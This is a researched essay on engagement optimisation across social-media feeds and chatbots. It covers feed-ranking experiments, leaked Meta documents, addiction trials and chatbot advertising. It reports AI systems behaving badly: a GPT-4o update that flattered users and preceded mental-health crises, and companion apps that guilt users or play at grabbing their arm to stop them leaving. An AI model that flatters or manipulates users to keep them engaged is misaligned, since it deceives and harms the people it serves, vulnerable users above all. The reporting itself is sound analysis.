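The protection that comes from hearing opposing messages is weaker inside an AI assistant. A television channel may carry adverts for both candidates in the same hour, but a person who asks her usual chatbot about a ballot measure gets one answer, with no reply from an opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a company that decides which positions its models will generate arguments for gains power even if every campaign has equal access to those models.

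A small effect could be enough in a close election. If a candidate leads by 51% to 49%, moving one voter in a hundred to her opponent produces a tie. An assistant that half of all voters use would have to change the vote of one user in fifty. That would be hard to do with occasional hints, because most campaigns achieve little and many of those users would have decided long before or would check elsewhere. It would be easier on an obscure ballot measure. When Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue about legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, opinions moved by more than 10 points, several times as far as they did on Harris and Trump. A company that wanted to steer policy would probably have more success with a technical rule on data centres, on which few people have an opinion and no rival campaign is running, than with a presidential election.

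## Field experiments on social media feeds

A chatbot can sway people only while they are talking to it, but software ranks what they see whenever they open a social media app. In simulations, a recommender that maximised clicks learned to polarise its users. Experiments on live feeds test whether ranking changes real people too.

These experiments answer different questions depending on what the researchers vary. If they change only the ranking rule, they learn how its effects compare with those of another rule. If they pay people to use an app less, or help them set time limits, they learn about habit and self-control but not which feature of the app holds people's attention. If they get people to leave a platform altogether, they measure the combined effect of losing everything on it, including birthday photos and local news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*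 pooled several studies in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts, and found that their well-being rose slightly. That rise may have come from no longer seeing the ranked feed, or from another change such as sleeping more.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes a February 2023 experiment that compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown them, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts they followed. Participants then rated each post, with the two sets mixed in random order.

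Someone who follows many angry people will have an angry chronological feed too. Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one therefore controls for whom users choose to follow, and any extra anger in the ranked feed comes from the ranking. The table shows how much posts in the ranked feed differed from those in the chronological one.

| Rating | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
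| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | not asked | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, +0.47 would mean that the average post in the ranked feed expressed more anger than 68% of posts in the chronological one.

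The last row matters most for the claim about engagement. Users liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. But they wanted its political posts less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so measuring time spent would not have revealed this problem.

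Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten posts that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it left out posts by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts avoided most of this problem. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

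Survey answers are also imperfect, since someone may say she doesn't want celebrity gossip but still enjoy reading it. The participants were younger than the average Twitter user and more likely to be Democrats. They rated individual posts on a single occasion, and someone who thinks worse of her political opponents just after reading an insult may forget it within hours.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

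Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign to test whether a week of posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes changes how people feel about the other party (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). *Science* published the study in November 2025, according to the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025).

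The researchers could run the experiment without X's help because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded and sent it to a language model. The model picked out political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or dislike of the opposing party. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

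The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Two comparison groups kept their usual feeds. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants knew the extension would alter what they saw but not in which direction, and that about three quarters said they had noticed no effect.

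Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those shown fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 points warmer than the comparison group, and those shown more ended it 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of growing hostility between American parties, though sampling error means either effect could be close to zero. But the two trials used separate groups and moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are a cause. The posts also made people angrier and sadder as they scrolled, although the researchers could not detect this in a survey after the week ended.

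It is less clear how much a calmer feed would hurt the platform's business. An early version of the study found no significant change in time spent on X. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they responded at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. ScienceBlog takes this as a sign that anger keeps people scrolling, but the early version found that hostile posts got no more engagement than milder political ones. People may have left sooner because their feeds contained less politics of any kind.

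Another group of researchers tested several alternative ranking algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that they reduced polarisation by an average of 0.03 SD. On a bell curve, a typical person would go from being less polarised than 50% of people to being less polarised than about 51%. There was no clear change in well-being or support for political violence. If the title is right, a platform could achieve this small reduction without losing engagement.

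### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues tested their own changes to the feed, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm X was running in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

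Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved political opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common, at 40.9% compared with 33.4%. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, opinion shifted by 0.12 SD. People did not change their party or feel differently about the two parties.

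Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions, probably because the algorithm had already changed which accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. It also made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal ones about 3% more common. Some people who saw these posts began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after a return to the chronological feed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

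The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated than the others. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but people who seek out a setting may also differ in ways that surveys don't record. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

The rightward tilt doesn't show that Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the year before, ordered it. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, under different owners. Conservative posts may have attracted more replies, or someone may have set the algorithm's weights to favor them, and users couldn't tell which from their feeds.

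### The 2020 election studies with Meta

The largest experiments on feeds found almost no political effect. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. They moved a random group of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months.

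These people spent much less time on both platforms. Guess and colleagues report that they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and less uncivil language on Facebook. Yet their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not detectably change. In the same project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). None of eight attitude measures changed. Removing reshared posts did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

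Researchers later disagreed about what Guess and colleagues had compared. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the published study did not mention them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time. They argue that readers may have credited Facebook's ordinary algorithm with a benefit that came from temporary safeguards.

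The changes probably don't account for all of the algorithmic feed's benefit. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is 100, the algorithmic share is about 59, and reversing a 24% fall would raise it to about 78, still below 100. This correction is rough because the two groups of researchers defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency period covered only part of the experiment.

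Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, Courthouse News reports. Meta said it had been open about them. Bagchi and colleagues identify a lasting weakness of such studies. Researchers register their plans in advance, but a platform can change its algorithm during a study, and could even do so to look better while it knows it is being watched.

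### Why only some experiments changed attitudes

| Study | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram algorithms switched off | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | More conservative on policy and news; feelings about parties unchanged |
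| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X moved down or added | About 2 points warmer or colder towards the other party |

These results conflict less than they seem to. In the studies of both companies, switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on users' attitudes. The Meta studies did not test the effect of starting to use the algorithm for the first time, and by 2020 most Facebook users had been using it for years.

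The kind of change matters as well as its size, because a chronological feed alters many things at once. On Facebook it removed some incivility but added political and untrustworthy posts, and these changes may have pushed attitudes in different directions. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to do harm. People also use X for politics more than they use Instagram for it, so an effect on one platform may not appear on the other.

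Some attitudes are also easier to change than others. Few people switch parties in seven weeks, whereas someone who has read little about Ukraine may form her opinion from whatever appears in her feed. A null result over three months does not show what happens over ten years, when small effects could add up or could fade as quickly as the anger did.

Effects on society as a whole are the hardest to measure, because the people in an experiment still share a platform with everyone else. Suppose that over several years, politicians learn that angry posts rank well and make theirs 10 points angrier. A woman who switches to a chronological feed still sees those posts. If her feed is 2 points calmer than her neighbour's, the experiment will measure an effect of 2 points, although the neighbour's feed would have been 12 points calmer if the platform had never ranked angry posts highly. These experiments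 could therefore miss a large effect, but that is not evidence that one exists.

### Time that people wish they had not spent

Political posts are only part of most feeds, and a person may object more to the time she spends on a feed than to its content. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app measured how long participants used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

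To measure habit, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the comparison group, so cutting back had made it easier to keep their use down.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they could always put their phones down when they meant to.

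Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that people would use these apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day on average, if they had no self-control problems. The excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. Such users can lose more than the model by Kleinberg and colleagues allows.

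The 31% estimate is less certain than the measured changes in use. It depends heavily on the model because it is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced. The study recruited participants through Facebook adverts during the pandemic, though weighting them to resemble the wider population raised the estimate. Short videos have since become far more common, which may have pushed the true figure higher.

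Not all of the overuse can be attributed to engagement optimisation, because the experiment did not change anyone's feed. In the same survey, many people also said they ate too much unhealthy food and exercised too little, and neither problem involves a ranked feed. An experiment that limited people's use of both a ranked feed and a chronological one could separate the effect of the ranking from the ordinary difficulty of stopping.

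People may also overuse something they are glad to have. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The student experiment on TikTok is a reason for caution about the larger figures, since people may pay for an app partly because everyone else is on it. Participants who earned the bonus reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 SD, mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and anxiety did not clearly change.

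### What a company would see in the same data

A firm that judged these feeds by engagement would have kept the ranked version every time, because Facebook and Instagram users spent much less time on chronological feeds and X users became more active when they switched the algorithm on. The firm would have counted the 48 unwanted minutes as a success. Its engagement figures would not have shown that readers were getting political posts they said they did not want, or that opinions about Ukraine had changed.

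The experiments mostly found modest differences between what feeds show people and what people want, at about a fifth of a standard deviation for political posts on Twitter, but a platform imposes these differences on hundreds of millions of people at once. The researchers saw what users saw but did not observe any firm's intent, and routine A/B testing could have produced the same feeds. Learning whether managers knew of the harm and accepted it requires the companies' internal documents.

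## Case reports from social media and chatbot companies

Companies rarely publish what their managers knew about a harm. Outsiders find out when an employee leaks documents, a court orders their release or insiders talk to a reporter. This evidence can show whether staff found a harm, whether managers heard about it and what they were willing to give up to reduce it, but not how common such conduct is. Leakers choose the most alarming memos, and lawyers quote the lines that help their clients. A company without a scandal may be well run, or its staff may simply be discreet. The companies' replies are also selective, since they usually write them after a controversy has started.

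### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and relatives. He said these were better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. *The Facebook Files*, a Wall Street Journal series that drew on them, reported a second motive for the change. Users had been commenting and resharing less during 2017, and staff feared that they might eventually leave.

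Facebook measured its success in points. A like was worth 1, a reshare without added text 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Before adjustments, a wedding photo that got 100 likes and 2 substantial comments would earn 160 points, while a post insulting a politician would earn 320 with 20 likes and 10 substantial comments.

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic or violent posts were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe complained that a change to Facebook's feed had pushed them towards attacking opponents, and one Polish party's staff estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%. Experiments on individual users' feeds can't detect this kind of platform-wide shift in what gets posted.

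Facebook staff proposed removing the boost given to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for posts about politics and health, but according to notes of a 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if that meant a material loss of meaningful interactions.

Zuckerberg replied in 2021 that it would be illogical to push angry posts for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside them. A spokesman added that divisions in American society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Both points have some merit, but neither explains why Facebook limited the remedy because of a measure of interaction.

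Facebook kept one harmful setting for three years without gaining any activity from it, which looks more like inertia than greed. The Washington Post reported from the same documents that, from 2017, Facebook gave an angry-face reaction as much weight as five likes. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry faces were especially likely to contain misinformation. When Facebook cut the weight to zero in 2020, users saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

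### Meta's income from fraudulent adverts

In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation of internal documents from Meta, Facebook's parent company. In late 2024 Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. In another document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day.

Meta's software banned an advertiser only if it calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Meta charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their adverts, which it described as a deterrent. The higher prices also meant that Meta earned more from each of these adverts it kept showing. People who clicked on a scam were likely to see more of them, because the system that personalises adverts counted the click as a sign of interest. The people who fall for scams can therefore receive the most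 without anyone planning it.

According to the documents, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, less than the $3.5 billion it was earning every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million.

Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view, that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts, and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue forecast, not a hard limit. It also said that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents did include plans to reduce the share of revenue from such adverts. Meta declined to give a corrected estimate, so the exact share remains uncertain, but even a third of the original estimate would be more than $5 billion a year.

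### The trials over addictive design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from the age of 6 and Instagram from the age of 9. Section 230, a US law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. The jurors therefore had to ignore the content she saw and judge design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains. Her lawyers only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her problems, not that the apps were the only cause.

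A majority of jurors decided that Meta and YouTube had been negligent, had known their platforms could harm minors and had failed to warn users adequately, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges in landmark social media*. They awarded Kaley $6 million, 70% of it from Meta. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and its lawyers pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life. YouTube's lawyers argued that she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for an average of about a minute a day.

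Both companies have appealed, and Meta argues that Section 230 should have blocked the case. Asianet Newsable's *Meta, Snap Reportedly Face New US Trial Over Youth Social Media Addiction* reports more than 6,800 similar lawsuits in the California state and federal courts. The verdict supports the claim that these two companies knew of a risk, but it concerns one woman and can't show how much harm feeds do on average.

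The Pulse of NH's *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles in Snap, Meta social* reports that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta will limit teenagers' time on its apps, close the apps to them at night and stop notifications during school hours. Part of the settlement depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026). This condition makes sense if teenagers would otherwise move to an app without limits. The states were trying to arrange the kind of enforceable agreement that the two firms in the race to automate needed.

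Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October. Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and by the end of the month Snap, which owns Snapchat, was the only company still expecting to face the jury, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta said it stood by its record, and Snap argues that Snapchat is mainly a messaging app that opens to a camera rather than a feed. A settlement can compensate a plaintiff sooner, but it also means executives have fewer occasions to explain under oath what they knew.

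Meta also lost two cases in New Mexico. The penalties were $942 million over harm to children and $25 billion for misleading users about their data and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal the $25 billion case, which did not concern addictive design.

### How flattery passed OpenAI's tests

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is unusually well documented. The company published its own account, and reporters for The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

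According to OpenAI, the main reward signal in training had been holding flattery in check, and the new ratings signal, together with changes to the chatbot's memory and data, weakened its influence. The checks before launch did not specifically measure flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's written rules for the model discouraged it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that such a test already existed, developed by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic in 2022.

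According to the reporters, users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the new version, which staff called HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but managers released it anyway. The flattery had in a sense shown up in the test results, but OpenAI mistook its effect on users for an improvement.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about the model's flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

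OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the version the company restored was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because reverting to an even earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Customers' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the worst version within days, but the milder one stayed in place for months.

Reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT, so neither number measures the harm it caused. A month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes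 on average, but this may be partly because unhappy people use chatbots more.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and it treats daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But HH had also done well on return visits. People can return to a chatbot because it flatters them as well as because it helps them, and the return rate alone doesn't show which.

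GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less, and some found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end. This is direct evidence that competition shaped OpenAI's targets, though the company could have met that goal by giving better answers.

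OpenAI did accept some harm to its business. ChatGPT missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate* (Palazzolo and Drew) dates the slowdown to GPT-5's release, when users complained about its personality and about smaller improvements than they had expected. The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from users who were attached to it. Fortune (2026) reports that about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, were still choosing GPT-4o every day.

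### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play a user in 1,200 conversations, chatting for a while before saying goodbye.

The apps answered 37% of these farewells with one of six tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others hinted that the user would miss something, such as a selfie. A few ignored the goodbye or role-played grabbing the user's arm. The rate was highest for PolyBuzz, at 59%. Flourish, a wellbeing app, never used these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

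De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments testing the tactics on a total of 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. People sent up to 14 times as many messages after a manipulative farewell as after a neutral one, though this was still only a few messages because hardly anyone keeps writing after a neutral farewell. The extra messages, which count as engagement even when they are complaints such as "I told you, I have to go", were explained by curiosity and anger and not by enjoyment.

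The tactics can also drive customers away. Participants who noticed the manipulation were more likely to want to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially after clingy or controlling replies. Hints about something interesting caused less resentment, so a firm that tested all six tactics would probably keep those. The study measured conduct and its effects but not intent. A company might have asked for such replies, or a model might have learned them from romantic fiction or from training on users' reactions.

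### How adverts came to chatbots

Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with adverts in 2024. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus have also carried them, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). OpenAI waited longer. According to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026), Altman called adverts in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort in 2024. But The Information reported that the vast majority of ChatGPT's nearly 900 million weekly users paid nothing, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) describes internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

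On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in the United States, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans would have none. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules:

- Adverts do not influence answers. They carry a label and, in the first format, appear below the answer.
- Advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI doesn't sell them users' data.
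- Users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 see no adverts, and none appear near topics such as health or politics.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chooses adverts based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts they have responded to before. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the free plan can opt out of adverts in exchange for fewer messages a day.

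OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. In late March more than 600 companies were advertising, but fewer than a fifth of eligible American users saw an advert on a given day, according to Infostart's *Hirdetések áraszthatják el az ingyenes ChatGPT-t is* (2026). By the end of August there were tens of thousands of advertisers and revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's own figures in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

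This is far less than OpenAI has told investors to expect. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports projections of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when ChatGPT is supposed to have 2.75 billion weekly users. Even if OpenAI had earned about $83 million every month since February, a rate of $1 billion a year, it would need almost six times as much in each of the last four months of 2026 to reach its projection for the year. By 2030 it would have to earn about $36 a year from each weekly user, compared with about $1 in August 2026.

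OpenAI could close some of this gap by showing adverts to more people, but it would also have to make each advert more effective. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies complained shortly before the August announcement that they weren't seeing results. Most campaigns now aim for clicks or outcomes such as purchases, and OpenAI says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In October it introduced adverts with large pictures, which it described in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model now interprets the conversation and runs the auction among advertisers.

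None of these changes breaks the rule that adverts must not influence answers. The e-book experiment showed how much that rule matters, but it leaves one gap. If someone asks about a draughty room, ChatGPT might suggest sealing the window or buying a heater. The second answer creates a better place for an advert, even if no advertiser influenced the wording. Training that rewarded advertising revenue could teach a model to prefer such answers, and users cannot inspect the training. OpenAI says it optimises answers only for what is most helpful.

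Some competitors have refused adverts or given them up. Anthropic mocked adverts in chatbots in its own advert during the 2026 Super Bowl, and Perplexity has retreated from advertising. Simon points out in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* that Anthropic mainly serves businesses, so refusing adverts costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. He is also wary of early promises. Google's founders once wrote that search engines funded by adverts would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", but Google now gets most of its revenue from adverts.

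### Whether chatbots will repeat the history of feeds

In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Luca Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, compares today's chatbot companies with social media firms that tested their own products and asked the public to trust the results. He thinks chatbots are worse in two respects. Researchers can collect public posts to see what a feed promotes, but only the user and the company can see a chat. Social media firms also have to infer people's weaknesses from their clicks, while chatbot users often state theirs outright. Williamson notes in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that the two executives in charge of OpenAI's advertising income both used to work at Meta.

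Someone who is unhappy with a chatbot can switch to another without asking her friends to move, unlike the students who felt trapped on TikTok. She would lose the old chatbot's memory of her, and the protests over GPT-4o suggest that a few people would feel they had lost a friend, but most users could leave easily.

Subscriptions are another difference between chatbot and social media companies, but needing customers to renew doesn't guarantee that a company will treat them well. Replika, one of the companion apps that respond manipulatively when users say goodbye, charges for some of its features. Paying doesn't always remove adverts either, since ChatGPT Go subscribers still see them.

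Business customers are harder to flatter, since a company that rents a model to write software will drop it if the software doesn't run. Social media feeds had no comparable customers, because the businesses that paid Facebook were buying its users' attention. But a shop that rents a model to talk to its own customers judges it by sales. If the model sells an $80 kettle by praising it, the shop is satisfied, and the person who bought it isn't a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic.

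Users can also recognise some of a chatbot's bad answers, whereas a feed has no correct order to check against. People go to a competitor when a recipe fails or a formula gives the wrong total. They are much less likely to recognise a slanted comparison of pensions or bad advice to send a sister an angry letter. Chatbots seem most likely to develop as feeds did where people use them for free to get advice they can't easily check.

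## Surveys, business data and company decisions on competitive pressure

The head of ChatGPT warned staff about competitors, but that is evidence from one company in an unusually fast-moving industry. To find out whether competition also makes ordinary firms adopt AI, researchers have counted users and surveyed executives. In two experiments, they told firms what their rivals were doing and checked whether the firms changed their plans.

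### How many firms use AI

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to do so within six months. In August the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that use had risen from 18% to 22% over eight months. The Bureau asks about AI in any business function, so a florist who drafts adverts with a chatbot and a bank that lets AI approve loans both count as users. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so older figures are not comparable.

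Large firms use AI more than small ones. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by workforce. Most of the firms that use AI do so to help with existing tasks, and only 2% of them have cut jobs. Other surveys give much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that around 70% of firms used AI. The figures probably differ because the surveys reach different firms and define AI use differently.

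*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, provides the best-known figures on AI agents. It covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, from chief executives to junior staff. At organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. An employer that uses agents widely only on its IT help desk would count as scaling them.

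### What firms get in return

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any contribution to operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant.

There is a similar gap among finance chiefs. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) reports that 80% of firms planned to invest in AI during 2026. The finance chiefs estimated that AI raised productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reports that the gains were much smaller when researchers calculated them from revenue and employment. John Graham, one of the researchers, thinks the benefits may be delayed and the finance chiefs may be optimistic.

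AI tools have increased developers' coding activity much more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan.

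The researchers blame the steps that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. In a simple model with that elasticity and equal weights, where A is AI's work, H is people's work and both start at 1:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI would raise it by just 26%. A firm that wants a larger increase has to speed up or remove the human steps.

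*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company whose managers told its programmers to double their output. The share of proposed code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes written with AI were larger and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically.

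This resembles the step in Critch's production web where boards stop meeting with their software, and it is the best evidence here that pressure for output can reduce human oversight. But the pressure came from a management target, which managers can set without a rival forcing them to.

App store data hint that some of the extra effort only moves customers between firms. Demirer and colleagues report that the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not. If people spend no more time on apps, a developer can gain users only by taking them from another, as in the race between two firms that automate. Another possible explanation is that nobody wanted the new apps.

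### What executives say drives them
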